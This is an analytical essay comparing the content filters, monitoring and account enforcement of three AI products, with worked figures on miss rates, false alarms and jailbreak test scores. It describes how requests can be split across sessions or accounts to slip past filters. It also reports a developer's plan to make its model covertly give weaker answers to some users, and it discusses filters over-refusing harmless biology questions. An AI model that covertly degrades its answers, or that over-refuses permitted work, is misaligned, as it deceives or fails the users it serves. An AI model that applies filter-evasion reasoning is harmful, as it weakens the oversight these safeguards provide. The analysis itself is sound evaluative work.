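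The same question can therefore produce an answer in Claude's own application and an error message in a product built on the API. The refusal category helps the product's developer explain the interruption. It also shows anyone probing the filter which subject triggered it, though they could probably infer that from their own question.

By the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic had moved most of its applications to a newer fallback model for flagged biology requests, but not for cybersecurity ones. The safety of a fallback depends on the model that receives the request, so replacing that model changes what a flagged user can obtain, even if the filter stays the same.

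### Google's three layers

Google published its account of Argon's protections on 13 October 2026, when it made the model widely available. The account consists of a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and a much longer technical document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). The report has about a page on safeguards that act while the model is running, less than a page on monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and eight pages on tests of the misuse safeguards.

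Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news article about Google's post, lists three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. Google first analyses the request and the conversation's context. Internal components then detect dangerous inputs that appear harmless. Finally, Google continuously monitors the model's reasoning and can interrupt a conversation that becomes problematic.

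*Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a blog post by Future AGI, which sells its own filters, gives more detail about the technology. It identifies the first layer as smaller models and the second as activation probes, and adds that the monitoring can cut off an AI agent mid-output. It links all three layers to Google's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Both accounts are second-hand but consistent with each other.

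The probes also fit what Google DeepMind had already published. In January, Kramár and colleagues wrote that their findings had informed the probes in Gemini products. But their experiments do not establish how Argon's probes work, because they used an older model, tested cybersecurity in the main experiments, and examined only what users sent. Monitoring that can interrupt Argon partway through a task must also examine what happens after the request.

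Google has another set of filters for its business customers. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes filters that customers cannot change, adjustable ones for common types of harm, and the option of using Gemini itself to check more complex cases. According to Future AGI, the adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, and have been off by default since Gemini 2.5.

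### One biology question in all three systems

OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the help it restricts. A graduate student who keeps failing to grow a respiratory virus might describe her procedure to an AI model and ask what to change. This help is dual-use because it could serve a vaccine project or an attempt to produce a weapon.

If she asks Astra, the topical classifiers will almost certainly flag the conversation. Astra may decline on its own. If it starts to help, the safety reasoner compares the response with its taxonomy and probably blocks it. If OpenAI treats her conversation as higher-risk, she may see a few lines, then a pause, and then the end of the reply. But the reasoner evaluates the response as well as the subject, so a general explanation of why viruses sometimes grow poorly might get through.

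With Fable 5, one of the newer biology filters would probably trigger. Anthropic describes these filters as responding to "topics related to" biology, and it chose broad coverage over precision. In the Claude app, the student would see a notice and get an answer from Opus. In another company's laboratory software built on Anthropic's API, she might get an error instead. If the request looked like an attempt to make a weapon, the older type of filter should block it. Opus has that protection too, so switching models would not let an attacker get around it.

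The outcome with Argon is the hardest to predict. A smaller model would examine her question and the earlier conversation, probes would check Argon's activations, and the monitoring would continue while Argon worked on its answer. Any of these checks might lead to an interruption. Neither Punto Informatico nor Future AGI mentions a weaker model that could answer in Argon's place, and neither explains which laboratory troubleshooting questions Google allows.

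The student would probably find Anthropic's app the most useful of the three, even though its filter may be the most sensitive. How often a filter triggers is therefore a poor guide to how much it restricts people unless you also know what happens after it triggers.

### From blocked replies to closed accounts

The student could also break her question into small parts that might each look like ordinary coursework, and ask them over several weeks. OpenAI expects such persistence from people who want to make weapons. It is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It therefore relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make the effort slow and difficult.

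OpenAI may put an account through deeper automated review, and in some cases human review, once the account reaches a certain level of risk in its monitoring systems. Repeated attempts to get practical help with a dangerous biological procedure or to link several software exploits together can count against an account. If OpenAI sees signs of malicious intent or steady escalation, it may also act against dual-use activity that would otherwise be acceptable.

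The consequences range from additional monitoring to a ban. OpenAI can put the account under stricter filters, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or remove access to advanced biology and cybersecurity help. For high-risk users, it has also expanded the context that its monitoring systems examine for cyber abuse, so a series of questions that seemed harmless one at a time may look suspicious together.

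Enforcement is harder when OpenAI sells access to another company. A tutoring service might send questions from 50,000 pupils through one account, and closing that account over one pupil's misuse would cut off the rest. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against that person alone. The identifier is optional, so some customers presumably don't supply it.

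Anthropic supplements its real-time biology filters with more powerful classifiers that run offline and look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. These classifiers can take longer over each conversation because no user is waiting for a reply. They run too late to block an answer, but can help Anthropic find new attacks and the accounts behind them.

Account enforcement works best against people who keep using the same account. OpenAI acknowledges in its threat model that a user may combine permissible steps across several accounts, products and tools. It also calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", because its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

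### What the three descriptions leave out

The table compares the filters, and its last row covers only the sources described in this section.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filters screen | Messages and activations in all conversations; replies in progress in higher-risk uses | Requests and replies, in the original constitutional classifiers | Requests, conversation context, activations and the model's reasoning |
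| Subjects | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; distillation; frontier AI development | Biology and cybersecurity, according to Future AGI |
| Action | Pause, then resume or block | Switch to Opus in Anthropic's apps; block by default in the main API; block harmful chemical and biological uses | Interrupt the conversation or the agent's work |
| Left unsaid | Size of the reasoner; trigger levels; which uses count as higher-risk | Size of the filters and trigger levels, in the card's introduction to them | Size, trigger levels and coverage by product, in the two outside accounts |

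Developers have less reason to withhold the size of their filter models than to keep trigger levels secret. Size matters because a small filter may misinterpret a request that the large model behind it interprets correctly. Activation classifiers reduce this problem by using the large model's internal state, but a text-based second check could still misinterpret the request. A developer could address the concern without disclosing the filter's size by publishing how the filter performs on difficult or disguised requests.

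For ordinary readers, the most important missing information is which products each filter covers, because a filter gives no protection in a product that doesn't use it. OpenAI first used its mid-reply pause for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. It then gave GPT-6 Luna the safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6 Luna, which it does not list among the first models with the pause. A reader of the Astra card therefore can't tell whether GPT-6 Luna has it. OpenAI might reasonably fear that a full list would direct attackers to the least protected product, but it has published similar details about its separate system for detecting misconduct by the model itself, including an interface that system does not cover.

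## How often filters miss harmful requests and block harmless ones

Even a filter that covers a product can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful requests that get through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. OpenAI instead reports *recall*, the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, so a recall of 95% means a miss rate of 5%. *Precision* is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, and it depends on how rare harmful requests are as well as on how good the filter is.

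### Why an accurate filter can be wrong about most of what it blocks

Suppose a chat service receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

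Only 95 of the 10,094 blocks are correct, which is a precision of 0.94%. The filter interrupts about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = h·r / (h·r + (1 − h)·f)

For half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one harmless request in 10,500. Measuring a rate that low requires a very large test. If testers send 1,000 harmless requests and the filter blocks none, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which in this example would mean 3,000 wrong blocks a day.

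A filter with low precision may still be worth using. If a wrong block only means a slightly weaker answer from another model, and a missed request might help someone make a weapon, 105 interruptions may be acceptable. To judge that, a reader needs the filter's recall, its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and some idea of how common harmful requests are. Recall alone is not enough, because a filter that blocked every request would have a recall of 100%.

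### What OpenAI reports about its filters

OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, that its two-tier filter had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so it missed about one in 19 harmful examples in biology and one in five in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with these figures, so readers can't calculate the filter's precision from them.

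OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by combining borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators particularly wanted the filter to catch, and synthetic examples of misuse it had not yet seen. The filter presumably does better on blatant requests. Astra's figures may differ, but these are still relevant to current products because GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

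OpenAI also reports separate recall figures for prompts and for the model's replies. In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on replies and 80.6% overall. If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught the example, then checking prompts as well as replies added less than one percentage point, because the two checks mostly missed the same examples. If their misses had been unrelated, the two checks would together have caught about 95%. In biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on replies and 94.8% overall, where unrelated misses would have given 98.7%.

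Red-teamers attempted six tasks that OpenAI designed to stand in for novel biological threats. OpenAI reports, as an early result, that the safeguards had a recall of 93.5% on the red-teamers' key prompts.

### Biology refusals by Astra, with and without its filters

OpenAI reports both kinds of error for Astra's own refusals of biology requests, without any filters. The table gives the share of responses that were safe and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

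| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Astra gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of the severe requests, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, which seems fair given the gain in safety. Refusal rates varied much more among earlier models. According to the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of the harmless biology requests and GPT-5.2 about 15%.

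Refusing too often can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores for resisting jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Developers should therefore always report scores on harmless requests alongside scores on harmful ones.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. The test, BioTIER, includes harmful requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and harmless ones that it thinks a model should answer. Astra answered 17.1% of the harmful requests, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1%.

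BioTIER counts both full blocks and "soft" refusals, in which the model replies but a jury of AI models decides that the reply doesn't substantively answer the question. The score therefore depends partly on the jury's judgment. Any substantive answer counts as a failure, whether it reveals a crucial laboratory step or repeats textbook material, so Astra's miss rate of 17.1% does not measure how often it gives dangerous help. SecureBio made a similar point in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, noting that the replies that were not refusals could vary substantively in risk.

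Astra scored between 97% and 99.8% on OpenAI's harmful biology requests without its filters, but only 82.9% on SecureBio's with them. The difference probably comes from the tests, since adding filters is very unlikely to make a model less safe. The two organisations used different requests and defined success differently. OpenAI counts a reply as safe if it contains nothing unsafe, so a careful partial answer can pass, whereas SecureBio requires a refusal. SecureBio also decided for itself which requests the model should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may permit some of them.

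BioTIER's 4.7% would also be the wrong false-alarm rate for the worked example. Most ChatGPT users aren't asking about biology, and the filter's first tier should pass a request for a cake recipe without sending it on for closer inspection. The 4.7% is more relevant to a biologist than to the average user.

### Fable 5's fallbacks and the retrained biology filter

Anthropic describes the compromise between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones as a "safety margin". The margin is a band of harmless or low-risk requests that the filter blocks because they are close to dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

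When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback to another model. This figure gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate, because it counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together, and the sessions without a fallback may include harmful requests that the filter missed.

The figure also averages over people with very different interests. If 4% of sessions touched on biology and the filter interrupted all of them, 96% of sessions would still have no fallback. A biology teacher might find Fable 5 unusable even though a programmer might never notice the filter.

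An anonymous test soon after the launch suggests that something like this happened. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of academic exam questions. The filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
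| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Chance could explain why the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, a difference the test's author stresses, because each subject had only 15 questions. But the rate for school biology was so high that, if its 15 questions were typical, the true rate was very probably above 78%. The overall rate of 36% is much less informative because it depends on which subjects the author chose. The test also can't show whether the computer security filter is precise, since exam questions about security differ greatly from the practical hacking tasks it is meant to stop.

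In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. That result covers only the model's own refusals, not blocks by content filters, so the card's summary would have misled a biology student about what using Fable 5 would be like.

Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked" because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026).

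Anthropic narrowed the filter by adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses to its rules, asking internal and external experts to comment, and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People should now be able to ask about lab results, symptoms and most educational biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

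If nearly every biology question triggered a fallback before the change, about 15 in 100 of the same questions would trigger one after it. That would be a large improvement for ordinary users. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't disclose what share of harmful requests the old or new filter misses.

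Readers can't work out the miss rate from the number of fallbacks, as the invented chat service illustrates. Suppose its engineers cut false alarms by 85%, from 9,999 to about 1,500. If the filter still catches 95 harmful requests, total blocks fall by 84.2%. If it now catches only 80, the miss rate quadruples from 5% to 20%, but total blocks fall by nearly the same amount, 84.3%.

Developers had been complaining about these interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them. The article appeared on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.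 The 85% reduction is probably the one from August, not a further one, since Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Google's coverage evaluations

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes separate tests of whether the model's safeguards cover the full range of harmful requests and whether they hold up against jailbreaks. The "coverage evaluations" take up about three pages, with one part on cybersecurity and another on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has the same division for cybersecurity.

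It makes sense to distinguish a filter's coverage from its resistance to disguised requests, because a developer would fix the two kinds of fault in different ways. A filter might recognise almost every plainly worded request for help with a nerve agent but miss disguised ones, or it might resist every known disguise but have no rule about one class of toxins. A filter that blocked every message about chemistry would have excellent coverage of chemical weapons, but it would also block harmless questions from chemistry students. A coverage score can therefore support a judgment about a filter's quality only alongside a false-alarm rate from the same filter at the same settings.

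### Why the figures do not make a league table

OpenAI's 94.8%, SecureBio's 82.9% and Anthropic's 95% measure different things, so SecureBio's lower figure doesn't show that it found the weakest system. OpenAI's figure is the share of difficult examples that a filter caught, SecureBio's is the share of requests that a whole system refused, and Anthropic's is the share of sessions in which a filter did nothing.

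The choice of test requests affects the result most. Developers often build tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, because easy tests no longer distinguish one model from another. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its set of challenging conversations don't represent average traffic. It also estimated that 99.9534% of all GPT-5.4 outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without other protections, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. That percentage is high partly because few people ask for harassment, so it is weak evidence of how the model responds when someone does.

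Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per message or per session. If a filter wrongly interrupts 1% of messages at random, about 18% of sessions with 20 messages will have at least one interruption, and a developer could accurately report either number. If a filter misses 19.4% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who needs only one answer and can try five different wordings has a 66% chance of getting past it, while someone who needs five separate answers, with one attempt at each, has a chance of about 1 in 3,600. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that works once will probably work again, but a miss rate per request still can't be read as the chance that an attack succeeds.

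Some scores are averages of graded marks rather than shares of requests. For Astra's cybersecurity refusals, OpenAI gives each response a mark between 0 (clearly disallowed) and 1 (safe), then averages the marks. An average of 0.95 could mean that five responses in 100 scored 0 or that ten scored 0.5, with the rest scoring 1. OpenAI then averages across its sources of test data, so a small source can count as much as a large one.

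Developers also define false positives differently, and sometimes a single developer uses more than one definition. In its explanation of the safety margin, Anthropic uses the term for blocks of harmless prompts. In the Fable 5.1 card, it uses the term for blocks of uses that the filter "is not intended to block". If a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question triggers a fallback, that is a false positive under the first definition but not the second, because Anthropic intends to block virology. Under the second definition, a company could reduce its false positives by widening the list of subjects it means to block, without letting any more questions through.

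Sample sizes and margins of error would at least show which differences might be chance. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but not for the biology refusals, the recall of GPT-5.6's filter or its summary of BioTIER. The anonymous test of Fable 5 gives the number of questions in every subject, so readers can tell which of its findings might be chance. They can't do this for the rise in Astra's refusals of harmless biology requests from 1.1% to 2.2% without knowing how many requests were tested. The difference would be about one request in a set of 100, and about 110 in a set of 10,000.

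## Different filters for different users, and filters that act without notice

Developers now offer one model under several sets of filters, so an approved security team, an ordinary subscriber and the holder of a suspicious account can send GPT-6 Astra the same request and get three different responses. A safety result in a system card, even a precisely measured error rate, therefore holds only for the configuration the developer tested and can mislead someone who uses a different one.

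### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. When Anthropic launched them on 9 June 2026, it offered Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters to the partners in Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. It also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic called both versions Mythos 5, although their filters block different requests.

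The same weights can therefore produce very different results on one cybersecurity test. Fable 5 roughly matches Opus 4.8 when flagged requests are passed to its fallback, but Anthropic reported in its launch post that Fable made no progress when set to block those requests instead. The second result is the most relevant to programmers who use the main API, where blocking is the default. Anthropic didn't try to evade the filters in this test, so the result is not evidence that they would withstand an attack.

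Anthropic sometimes tests one configuration and applies the result to the other. It found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and inferred that the level in Fable 5 would be similar because both use the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable if a filter only decides which model answers, but less reliable if a protection changes the model's behaviour, as one of Fable 5's originally did.

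With the 5.1 models in September, Anthropic opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for vetted users and said a similar programme for cybersecurity would follow soon. It also used Mythos 5.1 to power Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, so customers without direct access to Mythos can still benefit from its abilities for this purpose.

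### Who gets looser filters from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026. The Stack, a technology news site, reported at the launch that Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and that Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI has a separate programme for biology, and Google's cybersecurity equivalent is the Fairwind Program.

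| Programme | Who can apply | What the developer loosens | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Refusals of defensive security work, on some models | Specialised cybersecurity models; some requests on every model |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Refusals on more models, for work that includes writing exploits and testing defences | Systems the customer has no permission to test; some requests on every model |
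| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Life-science organisations | Limits on dual-use biology | The highest-risk categories |
| Google: Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and major technology platforms | Limits on dual-use security work, such as reverse engineering | Use outside security teams; resale |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, according to OpenAI's help page. The key is meant to stop criminals from taking over a trusted user's account, a risk included in OpenAI's threat model. Approved users must still switch Daybreak on for it to apply to their requests. They may not extend their access to customers, and OpenAI continues to monitor what they do.

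In biology, OpenAI vets institutions and reviews what they plan to do, so the graduate student with the failing virus experiment would probably need her university to apply. OpenAI's account of the biology programme doesn't include figures on how much more help members receive.

Google opened Fairwind on 2 September. Flynn (2026) reported in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that it had more than 650 partners, who would first get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised model, and a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record, and partners must track which employees use the model. These terms govern what partners may do with the model but don't specify which requests it will still refuse.

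The difference became more important when Google gave Fairwind members early access to its much stronger Gemini 4 Argon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported this on 1 October, before Google made Argon widely available. If "guardrail-free" is accurate, Google's tests of Argon's public filters are of little use for judging the version these defenders received, and preventing them from misusing it depends mainly on vetting, contracts and monitoring.

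### What Daybreak Blue changes in Astra

OpenAI publishes figures for the effect of Daybreak Blue. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit is a program that shows that someone could take advantage of a software flaw. Defenders use them to decide which flaws to repair first, but a thief could use the same program to break in. Cyber red-teaming here means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to test its defences. With Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws.

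Blue changes the safeguards but not the model, so the increases measure how much the standard safeguards block. Astra's 2.4% is therefore almost useless as a measure of its ability to write exploits. It also does not measure safety against a determined attacker, because OpenAI designed these tests to check whether the safeguards obstruct useful defensive work.

OpenAI used a separate evaluation, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to check what remains blocked. SiliconANGLE, another technology news site, says it measures how often a model refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests, which OpenAI calls "arbitrary" because they aren't limited to the defensive work Blue is meant for. This suggests that Blue leaves substantial restrictions in place. But the figure counts only complete successes, so it doesn't show how often Astra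 gave partial help on a task that a skilled attacker could then have finished alone.

Blue also allows more than its description suggests. It made the greatest difference on proof-of-concept exploits, red-teaming and checking whether a new flaw was exploitable. OpenAI's help page lists the first two as work for Red, and SiliconANGLE reported in August that Blue didn't support the third.

However, most people with Blue can't use the Astra configuration in the table. By the end of November, OpenAI was applying standard safeguards to Astra under Blue unless the customer's organisation also had Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, it required Red itself. GPT-5.6 Sol does have looser safeguards under Blue, so a verified individual could get the version that completed 90% of the exploit tasks. Someone who read only the Astra card could easily conclude that Blue also gives them a version of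 Astra that completes 92%.

### Stricter limits for high-risk accounts

OpenAI can also make Astra more restrictive. It trained the model with an adjusted cybersecurity boundary that rules out most dual-use requests the standard policy allows, and it applies a more conservative boundary of this kind to accounts it considers high-risk. This changes what the model itself refuses, and any stricter filters on the account apply as well.

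Astra has a similar setting for biology. With it on, the model scored 97.7% for safe responses. That score isn't directly comparable to the 97.0% Astra scored on dual-use biology requests under its normal policy, because the stricter policy covers a wider range of requests. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content when a user is known or predicted to be under 18.

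Two colleagues could therefore ask Astra the same question about a software flaw and get different answers because of what one of them had asked the week before. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the stricter boundary whether it tells users that the boundary applies to their accounts. The colleague who gets a refusal at least knows Astra declined, but may wrongly assume it would decline for everyone.

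This could also distort outside tests. A researcher who spends a week trying to jailbreak Astra might well trigger the account monitoring and would then be testing the stricter boundary. Astra would appear safer and more prone to over-refusal than it is for a new user.

### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic went further with Fable 5, which it designed to give users worse answers, without refusing or telling them, when their requests were aimed at developing frontier language models. It announced this on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quotes Anthropic's original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

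In these cases, Fable would still answer instead of switching to Opus, but Anthropic said it would limit Fable's effectiveness by methods such as changing the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small set of weights.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, the measure would have applied to 30% of their requests. AI laboratories probably send more than average, which would lower that share, but the effect on some of them could still have been considerable.

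The restriction reflected Anthropic's worry about developers with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that the people most willing to break those terms were the ones it most needed to stop. Anthropic explained the secrecy only later, in a statement that *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Because a hidden safeguard can be narrower, Anthropic said, it was able to release Fable quickly "with very few false positives".

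The backlash began within hours. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible cybersecurity and biology filters, even if they were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and wrote that he could no longer trust Fable in his field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used another visible filter. He suspected that it mainly wanted to protect its lead, because it had treated AI research differently from weapons and hacking.

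Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his warning that the measure strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". A restriction on rivals can both reduce danger and protect sales, and outsiders can't tell which purpose determined its design, especially when they can't see where it applies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the AI research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others.

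On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the new filter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic kept the restriction and added the national security argument that Claude shouldn't help adversaries of the United States optimise their chips.

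This answered the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's. Willison thought dropping the restriction entirely would be much better, and Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust. Users had little time to try the new arrangement. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page about the card, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive. Access later resumed.

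### Public in the card, invisible in use

Anthropic rewrote the card on 11 June and recorded in its change log that the safeguards and their description had changed. The new passage omits the hidden methods and the estimate of affected traffic. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about how the earlier safeguards might affect the model's alignment, since it was no longer relevant. The card now describes the current product more accurately, but anyone studying the dispute has to look for the original passage in other people's quotations.

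Publishing the measure allowed critics to find it and force a change, but it didn't tell any particular user whether an answer was weaker than it should have been. An engineer who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another model. Without a notice, she might spend days looking for a mistake in her own work, or publish a benchmark result that understates what Fable can do.

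Secrecy also makes a filter's errors much harder to count. The anonymous tester could count the 43 of 120 exam questions that Fable blocked because the blocks were visible. Anthropic claimed that its hidden measure had very few false positives, but nobody outside the company could have checked this the same way, because they couldn't have known whether a weak answer was deliberate or an ordinary failure.

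Anthropic's concern about probing is legitimate, but it applies equally to the cybersecurity and biology filters, which Anthropic made visible even though a successful attack on them could be at least as dangerous. The main difference was that the filter for AI development was not yet robust enough to withstand probing. Anthropic could have avoided the secrecy by delaying the release or accepting more false positives at first, and it did accept more false positives once users objected.

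A developer can disclose whether users will know that a safeguard has acted and still keep its triggers secret. Anthropic now discloses this for Fable's fallback filters on each interface. OpenAI could do the same for Astra's stricter boundary by stating whether it tells account holders that the boundary applies to them.

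## Scored attack tests: jailbreaks and prompt injection

A user who runs into one of these limits may disguise the request and try again. Developers attack their own models in the same way before release and report some of the results as scores in the system card. The score is usually an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed within a stated number of attempts, or a *defender success rate*, the share that fail. To interpret either rate, a reader needs to know where the attacks came from, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the content filters were on.

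### OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts

In its simplest test, OpenAI sends the same list of prompts to each model and counts how often the model refuses to give unsafe help. GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote the prompts, which cover biology, cybersecurity and violence, to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The production filters were off, as in all the card's jailbreak tests.

| Attack prompts | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
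|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

In biology, the attack success rate fell from 94.2% for Sol to 2.7% for Astra. OpenAI says its earlier models' poor results are "expected" because the attackers designed the prompts to beat those models. The rates therefore don't mean that Sol helped with 94% of the disguised biology requests it received from real users, or that Astra is 35 times as safe.

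This selection effect can be large. Suppose an attacker program generates 10,000 prompts, an old model complies with 100 of them, and the developer keeps those 100 as its test set. The old model scores 0% on the test, although it refused 99% of the original prompts. The developer then trains a new model that also complies with 100 of the 10,000 prompts, but the two sets of 100 are unrelated. On average, they share only one prompt, so the new model scores about 99% on the test even though it is no more robust overall.

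Astra's improvement is probably real, since tests with other attackers also suggest it, but the fixed set can't show how large it is. Sol's two scores may differ because Sol was weaker against biology attacks than cyber attacks, or because the biology set contained more prompts that an attacker had developed against Sol itself. The confidence intervals that OpenAI prints beside the scores don't help distinguish between these explanations, because they cover only the chance variation from using a limited number of prompts.

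The selection effect makes Astra look stronger as well as making Sol look weaker. Nobody chose the prompts for their success against Astra, so its 97.3% is likely higher than it would score on prompts that attackers had built to beat it. If OpenAI builds its next fixed set from attacks on Astra, Astra may well look as weak compared with its successor as Sol does here compared with Astra.

Half the prompts in each set came from what OpenAI calls a held-out attacker, one whose output it had not used to train Astra. This matters because a model trained on one attacker's prompts may learn to refuse only prompts like those. Astra refused at least 83% of the held-out attacker's prompts in cybersecurity, where its overall score was 91.5%, and at least 94.6% in biology. These minimums assume that it refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, so its training did carry over to an unfamiliar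 one. But OpenAI had also used the held-out attacker against earlier models, so the selection effect remains.

### Attackers that respond to the model

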